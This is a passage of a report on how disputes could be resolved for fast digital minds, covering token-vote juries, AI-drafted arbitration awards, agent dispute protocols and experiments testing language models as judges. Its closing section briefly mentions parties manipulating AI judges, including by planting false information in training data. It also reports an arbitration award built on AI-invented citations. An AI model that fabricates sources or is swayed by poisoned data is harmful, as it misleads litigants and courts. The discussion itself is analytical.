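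Most questions never reach a vote. Wen and colleagues found disputes in 558 of about 140,600 Polymarket events, or 0.4 percent, though the disputed events accounted for $972 million in trading. (They also found that language models' answers often matched UMA's final ones.) Assuming a claim is right until somebody challenges it saves a great deal of work, and digital minds could use the same approach for routine deliveries.

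The disputed events can be hard to settle. In one market, with more than $200 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued over whether that counted. UMA's voters decided that it did not, and some traders complained that a few large holders had too much power. UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

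A clearer example of concentrated power came in March 2025, when one participant with about a quarter of UMA's voting power changed the result of a $7 million market, according to Schuh (2026), in *Accord*. Someone with a quarter of the stake would hardly ever control a large jury under Kleros's random draw, but in a token vote they have a quarter of the power every time, and more if others don't vote. Schuh is promoting a rival to both systems, but this criticism follows from the voting rule. *Decentralized justice* also notes that such systems have no trusted official who could exclude voters with an interest in the outcome.

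Alibaba's marketplaces in China have used ordinary users as jurors without paying them or requiring a stake, much as eBay's community court did. These jurors have no financial reason to guess how others will vote or to read the case carefully. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* argues that a purely selfish juror would therefore toss a coin. That prediction is probably too pessimistic, since real volunteers may care about fairness or about the marketplace they use. But these juries depend on goodwill and on a company that checks who the jurors are and enforces their verdicts, and Kleros's founders wanted to avoid relying on either.

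### What sets the pace

Most of a case's length comes from the time allowed for people to read, vote and decide whether to appeal, since the software could count votes in moments. Kleros's token holders set these periods separately for each court. In the long paper's example, a software developer reads the evidence on the bus home and has three days to vote. At k = 1,000, that voting period would last 8.2 subjective years.

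Accord is Schuh's Kleros-like design for the Solana blockchain. In his example, a dispute over $2,000 of freelance work takes about four days, or 11 subjective years, with three jurors and if nobody appeals. Most of that is the 72 hours allowed for an appeal. Accord can close some voting stages early once every juror has acted, but the losing party needs at least some time to decide whether to appeal.

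A party can also appeal just to cause delay. If each round allowed three days for voting and three for a further appeal, the seller could pay $70 in fees to keep the buyer waiting another 16 subjective years. The rising fees and a cap on the number of jurors would eventually end the appeals, but a fast mind might have lost much of its career by then.

If the jurors ran as fast as the parties, the voting periods could shrink to seconds, and the blockchain would become the bottleneck. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which is 3.3 subjective hours at k = 1,000. Filing the case, drawing the jurors, submitting the hashes, revealing the votes and paying the winner would take at least five blocks if each step had to wait for the previous one. That is one minute on the clock and about 17 hours for the parties, even if the jurors decided instantly. If the escrow and the court were on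 different blockchains, sending the verdict between them could take several days.

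## AI-drafted arbitration awards and dispute protocols for software agents

Kleros's jurors may vote without properly explaining their decisions, which is one reason to doubt that their verdicts count as arbitration awards. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run private arbitrations since 1926, still issues reasoned awards signed by a human, but lets software do most of the reading and drafting.

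### An AI draft and a human signature

The AAA opened its "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Suppose a roofer says that a builder owes $30,000 for finished work, and the builder says the roof leaks. Both must opt in; otherwise the case follows the AAA's traditional process. The roofer files a claim with supporting documents, and the builder responds. The software then picks out each side's claims and arranges them into a single account of the case. It also proposes a conflict-of-interest checklist for the parties to review.

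The parties next confirm that the software has understood their submissions, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The software drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary, signs and issues. The arbitrator may also reject the software's analysis altogether (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026).

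Asking the parties to check the software's summary is an easy way to catch a misread invoice, but it won't catch a misapplied contract clause, because only the arbitrator checks the software's decision. Gorer worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Unlike Shenzhen's judges, who choose the winner first, the AAA's arbitrators receive a draft that already names one, so automation bias could change the result as well as the reasoning.

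Law360 (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on about 1,400 of its own documents-only construction cases, and that comparable collections may be hard to find for other kinds of dispute. There would be no past awards to train on for disputes that only digital minds could have.

The AAA expects the system to save 20 to 25 percent of the time and about 35 percent of the cost. Gorer, also citing the AAA, puts the cost saving at 35 to 45 percent. These figures are the provider's own forecasts. Even if they are right, a case that used to take 100 days would take at least 75, or about two subjective centuries at k = 1,000. Costs presumably fall more than time because parties pay for the arbitrator's hours, while much of a case's duration is spent waiting for people to file and reply.

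The American Arbitration Association does not appear to have published how many cases its system has handled or how often arbitrators change the drafts. Its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides for the United Nations' trade law commission, describes the system as still limited to construction cases in February 2026, with commercial cases planned. The slides use "human parity" as the benchmark for accuracy and mention tests against completed cases, but give no results.

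### The case for removing the human

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) argue in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* that software should decide the whole case. Gandall and McLaren have a commercial interest in this, since they run Fortuna Arbitration, which sells an automatic arbitrator called Arbitrus.

Gandall and colleagues treat a contract as a small legal system that the parties write for themselves. They think its main weakness is ambiguity, because neither party can be sure how a human judge will read an unclear clause, and that a machine would be more predictable and cheaper. They accept that nobody could hand the American courts to a machine overnight, but argue that companies could adopt automatic judges one contract at a time. The Federal Arbitration Act already makes most arbitration agreements enforceable and gives effect to the method the parties choose for appointing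 an arbitrator. As more of life moves onto private platforms, they expect private judging to displace much of the public court system, an outcome they call the "Arbitration State".

Kieffaber had earlier imagined a law that people could consult before acting, with any later ruling guaranteed to match the answer they received. This would be valuable to fast minds because preventing a dispute avoids the delay of resolving it. Arbitrus does not offer such advance answers. The Federal Arbitration Act prohibits partiality, and Gandall and colleagues say it is unsettled whether advising one party in advance would count.

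Their evidence is thinner than their claims. They say Arbitrus already performs as well as human arbitrators, and they tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes. The results they highlight are no invented sources, no incomplete answers and two "ungrounded" sources. An arbitrator could do that well on sources and still rule for the wrong party. (The next section covers experiments that measure how well models decide cases.)

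The promised saving also depends on the comparison. The paper says Arbitrus cuts the cost of a dispute by 90 percent, from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. But in a footnote it estimates that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a dispute worth less than $75,000, before lawyers' and administrative fees, and says that Arbitrus could do the job for half that. A 50 percent saving is still good, but much smaller than the main claim.

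For digital minds, the better argument for full automation is that they would not have to wait for a human arbitrator to read the draft. Gandall and colleagues don't need to make this argument for their human customers. Full automation would also remove the only independent check on the draft.

### An award built on invented cases

A human signature is a weak safeguard if the person signing has not checked the text. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan set aside an award that relied on nonexistent legal sources. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

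A company that housed adults in need of care claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for 23 months in which it had places available but received no payment. Its contract allowed 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice did not arrive until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late. He cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find any of them, and the reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

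Sheehan set the award aside on procedural grounds, not for being wrong in law. Quebec courts may not reopen the merits of an award, and the province's Court of Appeal had in any case already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. The parties had agreed to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten people, so they were entitled to that person's own decision. The invented sources were the only legal support for Jeanniot's reasoning, so Sheehan inferred, without requiring expert evidence of AI use, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority to an AI.

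He gave several reasons for the rule against delegation. Arbitrators have to keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Writing reasons also tests a decision, since a judge may not discover that a first impression was wrong until trying to justify it. Liu and Li had the same worry about judges in Shenzhen.

Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review*, Mayer Brown reports. He said he had decided the case and written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and did not check what it produced. If this is true, the AI did not decide anything, and Sheehan was too quick to infer delegation from the false citations. False citations are good evidence that an arbitrator failed to check the text, but weaker evidence about who made the decision.

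The result may have been correct, given the real precedent on notice requirements. Sheehan answered that a party could reasonably think proper research would have changed the arbitrator's mind. Such an award might be harder to challenge under English law, which requires the challenger to show "substantial injustice". Mayer Brown expects that a challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations.

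Sheehan added that courts should not annul every award that contains a wrong reference or involves AI drafting, because the AI's role might be minor. But the extent of that role may be hard to establish. Jeanniot's sources were easy to expose because anyone could look them up. If an arbitrator signed an AI's draft unread and all its citations were real, the parties might never know, a difficulty that Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* also raises. As models invent fewer sources, enforcing a ban on delegation will depend more on arbitrators admitting what they did.

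Correcting the award was also slow. The court took about five and a half months to rule on the challenge, or about 460 subjective years at k = 1,000. It then gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, or another 164 subjective years.

### Whether an arbitrator must be human

The Quebec judgment doesn't settle whether two parties could deliberately appoint an AI. Much of Sheehan's reasoning rests on respect for the parties' choice, which would seem to favour an AI they had chosen. But he also doubts that software can apply human values that change with the circumstances, and he fears that the public would lose confidence in decisions by a "disembodied or opaque machine". These objections seem partly out of date, because he describes programs as following fixed logic to a predetermined result, which is a poor description of a language model.

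French law is clearer, since Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets only a natural person act as an arbitrator, as Mayer Brown explains. Even a perfect emulation of an experienced French judge would presumably be ineligible unless the law came to treat emulations as natural persons.

In the United States, Gandall and colleagues rely on the freedom that the Federal Arbitration Act gives parties, but courts have yet to confirm that it allows them to choose an AI arbitrator. The closest case so far is *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an award because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to write it. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether such use would invalidate an award. Even a ruling for LaPaglia would not have settled whether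 parties can choose an AI arbitrator, because the case concerned a human arbitrator's alleged use of AI without the parties' agreement.

The AAA's slides list AI as a formal member of a tribunal among the "emerging questions". For now, the AAA avoids the issue by having a human sign the award. Digital minds with their own courts could allow any arbitrator they liked, but an award would still have to satisfy human law if they needed a human court to enforce it.

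### Legal terms that software agents can find

AI agents already buy services and make payments for people and companies, often without settling what happens if something goes wrong. In June 2026 the AAA and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to address this. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the other founding contributors.

The protocol is a shared format for publishing the legal side of a deal so that agents can find and verify it. Payment systems record what a buyer paid, and identity systems record who acted. The protocol adds the terms, the law that governs them and the place to take a dispute, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Any organisation with a web server can use it without a blockchain. In the survey dispute, the buyer's agent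 could have read the seller's terms before paying and recorded which version it accepted.

Bridget McCormack, the AAA's chief executive, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that agents need this kind of infrastructure. Contract law relies on ideas such as consent, notice and intent, which are hard to apply when a program makes a deal under broad instructions. Courts could still use the law of agency to bind a company to what its software agreed, for instance if the company later ratified the deal. One error could also recur across millions of transactions and lead to a class action, and some new payment methods can't be reversed. Hoffman told Consumer Finance Monitor, a lawyers' blog that interviewed them both, that courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time; it is unclear whether that will be fast enough.

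The argument seems right about the need for records, since the parties can hardly argue about a contract if neither can prove its terms. But the AAA sells dispute resolution, so it would benefit if more contracts named a forum. McCormack says the agent economy needs this service "at machine speed", but the protocol does not provide that by itself. An agent can use it to find out in milliseconds where to bring a claim, but resolving the claim could still take months.

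### A valid record is not a performed contract

The *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* goes further and sets out how to decide the claim. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes it on behalf of a company called SwarmSync.AI. It is an individual draft submitted through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and posting one does not make it a standard. The April version carried the label "Standards Track", but the September version is only "Informational", and the task force's page for it shows no intended status at all. (Stone also credits much of the design to a brainstorming session among what appear to be AI agents.)

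The protocol's most useful idea is to distinguish proof that an agent did something from proof that it did what the buyer wanted. Suppose the survey seller's agent keeps a signed log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The log might prove that the agent sent a particular file at noon on Tuesday, but it can't prove that the file was a decent market survey.

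Stone therefore separates disputes about the record from disputes about the work. Code should decide, without an arbitrator, complaints that the log is broken, that the agent's credentials had expired or that the agent exceeded its written authority. Complaints that the work was poor, late or unfit for its purpose, or that the instructions were unclear, go to a panel. The design has a gap, because the function meant to release the money requires a ruling signed by an arbitrator, and arbitrators are not allowed to hear disputes about the record.

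The parties can reduce the second group by putting automatic checks into the contract. The survey buyer could have required at least 1,000 responses, all dated after June, and a file of old figures would then have failed the check on delivery. Stone doubts that most buyers will write good checks, so he wants software that turns ordinary English into them. He also warns that the protocol aims to settle more than 90 percent of disputes automatically but doesn't guarantee it. He suggests that about 40 percent of Kleros's cases depend on unclear terms, but the only source he lists for Kleros is its website.

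In his main example, an accurate log is not enough to settle the dispute. A small business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, and the agent books one in Maine when the owner meant Oregon. The contract contains no checks. The panel refunds $175 and lets the hotel's side keep $75 because the instructions were ambiguous. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee, since under the rules it counts as having lost, so it ends up with $162.50 of its $250.

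### Steps and deadlines in Stone's protocol

Suppose the survey cost $600 and the buyer is a company acting through an AI agent. The agent notices the old figures and raises a flag, which has no legal effect. Only the company can file a dispute, because Stone lets people and organisations, but not their agents, bring one. The company pays a $60 fee, and the money for the survey stays in escrow. Software draws arbitrators at random from an approved list that SwarmSync.AI maintains. Both sides submit evidence, up to 10 megabytes in total, and each item goes into the same kind of linked record as the original log. The panel deliberates and signs a ruling, and the payment service carries it out. These steps have named states: flagged, filed, assigned, evidence open, under review, ruled and settled. A case can also end because the company withdraws it or misses a deadline.

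AI panels hear disputes worth up to $1,000, and human panels hear larger ones. Either side can appeal once to five new arbitrators, at least four of whom must agree. The appeal fee is one and a half times the original fee.

| Time limit | AI panel | At k = 1,000 | Human panel | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To raise a dispute | 72 hours | 8.2 years | 14 days | 38 years |
| To issue a ruling | 4 hours | 5.5 months | 24 hours | 2.7 years |
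| To appeal | 12 hours | 1.4 years | 48 hours | 5.5 years |

Stone sets no length for the evidence stage, so the total could be longer. The AI panel's longest time limit is the 72 hours the company has to decide whether to complain, which is sensible for a business with human staff. A digital mind that could file for itself wouldn't need that long, but the protocol would first have to recognise it as a party rather than as somebody's tool.

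The two versions also differ on what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. In April, Stone required an automatic refund to the buyer, so a dishonest buyer could have won by flooding the panel with traffic until time ran out. The September version recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel, although its table of limits still lists the refund. The newer rule is safer, but a dispute can now remain undecided after the deadline.

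Stone also became more cautious about the law. The April version presented the parties' advance agreement to arbitrate as enough to make the system enforceable, but by September he accepted that enforceability would depend on the jurisdiction and the facts. He also wants a 90-day trial alongside real transactions before any launch, to find out whether buyers write usable checks and whether panels meet their deadlines, which are untested until then.

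### Leaving the deadlines to the provider

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), another individual draft, comes from a company called Consulate and had an expiry date of April 2026. It takes a looser approach, standardising the messages that pass between the parties, the dispute service and the panel but leaving the rules, fees and deadlines to whoever runs the service. Agents can file disputes themselves, without waiting for a human to approve the claim.

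In his example, a service must respond within 200 milliseconds under a customer's contract, and the customer's agent claims $5,000 because the service was slower. This dispute is easier to decide than one about the quality of a survey, since the logs should contain the response times and the contract can set the compensation. The panel in the sample award has two AIs and a human. It issues its decision both as data that software can act on and as a document people can read.

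Kotecha promises resolution in "days, not months", but a provider whose panels contained only AIs could set much shorter deadlines without changing the message format. His draft is therefore easier to adapt to fast minds than Stone's, but it protects them less, because a provider could give a party too little time to answer and then rule against it by default. The sample award still gives the losing side a human timescale of 30 days to pay, which is 82 subjective years at k = 1,000.

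### A court for an agent economy

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, imagines an economy of AI agents built on a blockchain that his organisation, the NetX Foundation, is developing. His main concern is that today's agents often plan a task, carry it out and judge the result themselves. He would divide these powers, as a constitution does, among separate bodies that set the rules, do the work and check it. Serious disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that makes decisions through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain.

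Ruan illustrates the design with agents that settle payments across several currencies and legal systems. If a Judicial DAO referred a dispute to a human panel and gave it 72 hours to decide, agents running at k = 1,000 would wait about eight subjective years. The checking body has to approve results before the system releases them or takes any irreversible step, so an unresolved dispute could also delay uninvolved agents who can't start their own work until the disputed payment goes through.

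## Experiments with language models as judges

The AI panels in Stone's and Kotecha's protocols might meet their deadlines, but neither draft offers evidence that the panels would decide cases well. Most of what we know about how well language models decide cases comes from experiments comparing their decisions with earlier human decisions in the same cases.

### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the model had to decide whether to uphold a lower court's ruling on a man accused of war crimes. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court or went against it. The law gave no weight to whether the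 defendant was likeable, so a judge who followed it strictly would respond only to the precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The defendant's character did sway the federal judges, who followed precedent less closely than GPT-4o. Law students in the same experiment ruled much like GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, tried to get GPT-4o to take sympathy into account by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it to consider sympathy. Neither instruction worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

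Other models seem to behave similarly. In six further experiments, with about 50,000 decisions by models and people, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told either to follow the law or to do justice, and they largely ignored the other. The human participants, who included judges, balanced the two. This time, asking the models to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

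### Rules and standards

Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a different problem. A legal rule settles a question by a simple test, such as a speed limit, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, calls for judgment. Judges may have more discretion under a standard, and the experiment examined whether models do too.

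The case was a lawsuit over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. The judge sat in a third state, Wyoming or South Dakota, and had to decide which state's law governed the claim. In one version the judge had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while in the other the judge had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

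GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard. The human judges, whose decisions came from an earlier experiment, made errors under both. They followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Spamann and Klerman (2023), who ran the earlier experiment, report in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule instead.

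Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they admit this may be unfair to the judges. A standard gives a judge discretion, so an answer that differs from the obvious reading isn't necessarily lawless. The perfect score also covers only one narrow legal question with agreed facts, so the models did not have to decide which witness to believe or what a badly written contract meant.

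### Whether strictness is a merit

A formalist judge applies the rules as written, whatever the result. The models were better judges than the humans if judges should be formalists, which Posner doubts. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges are presumably better at the job than students, so if they are also the ones who depart from the rules, knowing when to depart may be part of the skill.

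This argument fits the war-crimes case better than the car accident. A judge who is moved by a defendant's character may be showing mercy, or may just be favouring likeable people. In the car accident case, however, Spamann and Klerman found that judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. Many seem to have applied the wrong test, perhaps out of habit, which is hard to defend as wisdom.

Posner also attributes the models' behaviour to learning law from published opinions, which present each decision as the product of legal reasoning even when the judge decided for other reasons. He calls this the "official story". A model trained on it would learn how judges justify their decisions but not how they make them.

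One large advantage of a strict judge for digital minds is that parties could predict its rulings from the contract. Suppose the survey contract says only that payment is due if a file arrives by Tuesday, and the seller sends a file of old figures on Monday. A strict judge might well make the buyer pay. That seems harsh, but the next buyer would know to ask for fresh figures, and fewer disputes would follow.

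The disadvantage of strictness would appear in cases that lawmakers never imagined. Human law assumes that a debtor remains one person. If a mind copies itself, a strict judge could hold that the copy owes nothing because it signed nothing, and every debtor could then easily escape its debts. A judge with more latitude might notice that the rule no longer served its purpose. Strictness is therefore most useful in routine trade and most dangerous in disputes that only digital minds could have.

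### Rewording the question

Kolt contrasts Posner and Saran's results with Jonathan Choi's paper *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi asked models what legal language meant while changing things that should have made no difference, such as the phrasing of the prompt and the method of turning the model's output into an answer. He also compared models that were trained differently. The answers varied so much that a judge who wanted a particular result could keep trying until a model gave it.

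Posner and Saran found near-perfect consistency and Choi found very little, but they measured different things. Posner and Saran tested whether a model reaches the legally correct answer when the law is fairly clear. Choi tested whether its answer stays the same when the wording changes and the meaning is open to argument. The same model could do very well on the first test and badly on the second.

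Real courts need judges who can pass both. The parties write most of what a judge reads, and each of them will describe the dispute in the words that help its own side. If phrasing alone can change the result, the better writer has an advantage that has nothing to do with the merits. (Human judges aren't immune to this either, so the useful comparison would be how far the same rewording moves each of them.)

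*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article by James Grimmelmann and colleagues, argues that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Its first objection is that models are unreliable, which better ones could fix. Its second is that anyone, human or computer, can put words on a page, and supporters of AI judges have no convincing account of what would make those words legitimate legal interpretation. Better test scores don't answer the second objection. In private arbitration, the parties' consent might answer it if both freely chose the model, but not in a court that people cannot opt out of.

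Consenting to "an AI judge" would also leave a lot undecided, because even perfectly consistent models can disagree completely with each other. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises a study of 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract. Given the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Advising a client is different from judging a case, and Rizner works for a company that sells legal software. Still, the gap is far larger than the one between ChatGPT and Claude in the Lemon complaints that Kleros's staff tested.

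Some law professors have proposed that contracts name the model that will interpret them, much as contracts now name the governing law. This would make the result more predictable, but the parties would have part of their dispute earlier, when negotiating which model to name. A company that expected to break many of its contracts would have a reason to insist on a lenient model, and the other side might not know enough to object.

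Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable guides to what words ordinarily mean. This would be a greater concern in disputes involving digital minds, because the company that trained the judge might also have built one of the parties.

### The quality of the reasons

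A judge can reach the right result for bad reasons, and the loser may then have trouble accepting the decision or knowing what to appeal. CourtReasoner (2025), by Sophia Simeng Han and colleagues, tests models' legal reasoning. Models write the kind of analysis found in American court opinions, including arguments for either side, and legal experts assess the results. More than half of the outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments, and irrelevant citations were also common.

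Those models are at least a year old, and writing errors of this kind have probably become rarer. Posner raises a problem that may persist. A model can write plausible reasons for a decision, but he says it isn't clear that those reasons produced it. The same is true of humans, as his point about the official story implies. The difference may be that lawyers have much more experience guessing what drives a human judge's decisions than a model's.

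### Insurance claims and domain names

The experiments described so far used invented or simplified cases. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) used real disputes, including 104 about car insurance from India's national consumer commission and 351 about domain names that WIPO's experts had decided in 2021. The researchers kept only domain-name cases in which the person who registered the name had replied, because the others are usually one-sided.

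The researchers tested three small models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Each received a structured summary of the dispute, with the facts, the points of disagreement and both sides' arguments, but without the outcome. They tried three sets of instructions. Under the simplest, the model only had to name the stronger party. Under the most detailed, it had to rate every argument as strong or weak, name the stronger party, and then accept or reject each demand. The researchers also combined the three models by majority vote, which gave twelve combinations of model and instructions for each type of dispute.

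| | Car insurance | Domain names |
|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 104 | 351 |
| Correct winner if you always pick the usual winner | 66% | 67% |
| Correct winner, best of the twelve combinations | 80% | 73% |
| Correct on each demand if you always give the usual answer | 60% | 58% |
| Correct on each demand, best combination | 63% | 63% |

The best of the twelve results on the insurance cases was 80 percent, but a rule that always sided with the policyholder would have been right in two thirds of them. The difference is only about 14 cases out of 104, and picking the best of twelve results slightly overstates the models' accuracy. The models did worse on the individual demands, where they hardly beat a rule that always gave the same answer. This matters because a court has to decide what the winner gets as well as who wins.

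Rating the arguments first raised the three models' combined score on the insurance cases from 67 to 80 percent. But on domain names, all three models leaned towards the complainant. With either the simplest or the most detailed instructions, Mistral scored no better than always picking the complainant, and Pawar and colleagues note that it chose the other side in only two disputes. Even the setting that was best at recognising both kinds of winner identified only 31 percent of the cases that the other side had won, so a platform that used such a judge would reward people for filing claims.

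The summaries may also have made the task too easy. Models wrote them from the published decisions, so the facts were those a human decider had selected while explaining the result. In a live dispute, nobody has yet sorted the evidence. The summaries contained errors too. One listed an argument under the wrong party, which weakened the insurer's case.

These were among the weakest models in any of the experiments, and Pawar and colleagues chose them partly because of a limited budget. Their system is also meant to assist a human rather than replace one. The scores are poor evidence of what a leading model could do now, but the tendency to favour the usual winner is worth testing for in any model, since overall accuracy can hide it.

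### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Wen and colleagues tested stronger models on 259 disputed real-money bets from Polymarket. All had since been settled through UMA, the system in which token holders vote. Five models with web search judged how each bet should be settled under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer all three times |
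|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The last two rows show why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer much more consistently than the ordinary version but agreed with UMA less often. Asking an identical question three times is also an easier test of consistency than Choi's, because the wording never changed.

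Agreement of almost 90 percent is encouraging, especially as people had disputed each of these results, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but they relied on the instruction alone to enforce this, so a model that ignored it could have found the answer online. They also don't report how well a fixed answer would have done. If most disputed bets ended in "no", always answering "no" would have scored well too.

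Finally, UMA is sometimes wrong. If the sample included the market that one large token holder swung, a model that judged it correctly would have lost a point. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27 cases, and the score doesn't show which was right. Every experiment that uses human decisions as the answer key has this problem, and it gets worse as models improve, because a judge better than the humans would still be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them. An independent panel could review the 27 disagreements without knowing which answers came from the model, which would take fairly little work.

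The models were much worse at predicting which bets people would dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules for 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. Claude was right 57 percent of the time, DeepSeek 54, Qwen 47 and GPT-4o 40, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They conclude that the wording of the rules does little to predict disputes, which arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports.

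GPT-4o's score suggests otherwise, because it is too low to be due to chance. Its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 254 of the undisputed events and only 144 of the disputed ones. Reversing all its answers would have given 60 percent accuracy, higher than any other model's. So the rules probably do contain some information about which events will be disputed, and the models misread it. This matters to fast minds, because rewriting an unclear contract before signing would take them much less time than waiting for any kind of judge.

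### How long a decision takes

Neither Pawar and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report how long a decision took or what it cost, although speed and price are the usual reasons for wanting an AI judge. The domain-name decisions averaged about 3,450 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 14 minutes just to read one, which is nearly ten subjective days for parties at k = 1,000.

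Suppose a language model took one minute to read the file, search for evidence and write its reasons. This is a guess, and the time would vary greatly with the model and the case. At k = 1,000, the parties would wait about 17 subjective hours. Asking the model three times and taking the majority need not lengthen the wait, since the three runs can happen at once. At k = 1,000,000, however, the parties would wait almost two subjective years, and today's models could not simply run faster to match. Speed would then matter more than accuracy, because the parties might prefer a less accurate judge that answered in a second.

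### Simulated parties who sue each other

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let software agents create their own disputes, whereas a researcher supplied a finished dispute in the tests above. They simulated an isolated town with one company and three workers. The company tried to maximise its profit, and the workers tried to maximise a score based on their cash, hours, wages and safety. Each agent acted twice a month for four simulated months. Workers could respond to perceived exploitation by negotiating, striking, damaging property or suing. The same model, DeepSeek-Chat, played the parties, the judge and the legislature. The team ran each version of the town six times.

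In one version, the town began without laws and the legislature wrote them in response to lawsuits. Once the legislature closed a loophole, the company looked for another way to cut costs. The workers ended with an average welfare score of 67.5, compared with 58.8 in a town that never had laws.

In another version, the legal system was corrupt. Any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70 percent chance of flipping to favour the company. The workers sued about half as often, 3.7 times per run instead of 7, and turned to protest and sabotage. The company's lawsuits rose from 0.8 per run to 4.3.

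That last result is the clearest, since it is large compared with the variation between runs. Other results are less certain. When workers had to pay a fee and be absent for a day to sue, their average score was 69.6 instead of 74.7, but a gap of that size could easily be chance with only six runs.

It is also hard to tell how much the agents were reasoning about their situation and how much they were repeating familiar stories about bosses and workers. In a separate part of the project, simulated people chose whether to attack someone in a bar. For one rich country, the assault rate was 0.25 percent with Qwen 2.5, almost exactly the recorded rate, but 12 percent with Llama 3.3. The results of simulating a society of litigants would presumably depend just as much on the model used.

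The simulation is nonetheless the closest thing to a test of software parties in a software court, and it raises a concern that accuracy scores don't measure. If parties can tell that a court favors one side, the weaker side may stop bringing cases. Platform operators who looked only at decided disputes could then wrongly take the lack of cases as a sign that parties were satisfied.

### Parties who try to manipulate the judge

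None of these experiments included a party who was trying to mislead the model, but many real litigants would try to. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal AI, describes a simulation of a related problem. In the simulation, called LegalSim, agents search for strategies that obey every procedural rule and still do harm, so that rule-makers can fix the rules before anyone exploits them.

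Someone could also influence a model long before any dispute. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, one speaker cited research showing that outsiders can cheaply plant false information in models' training data. This would be a clumsy way to win a single case, but a party that expected thousands of similar cases might find it worthwhile.

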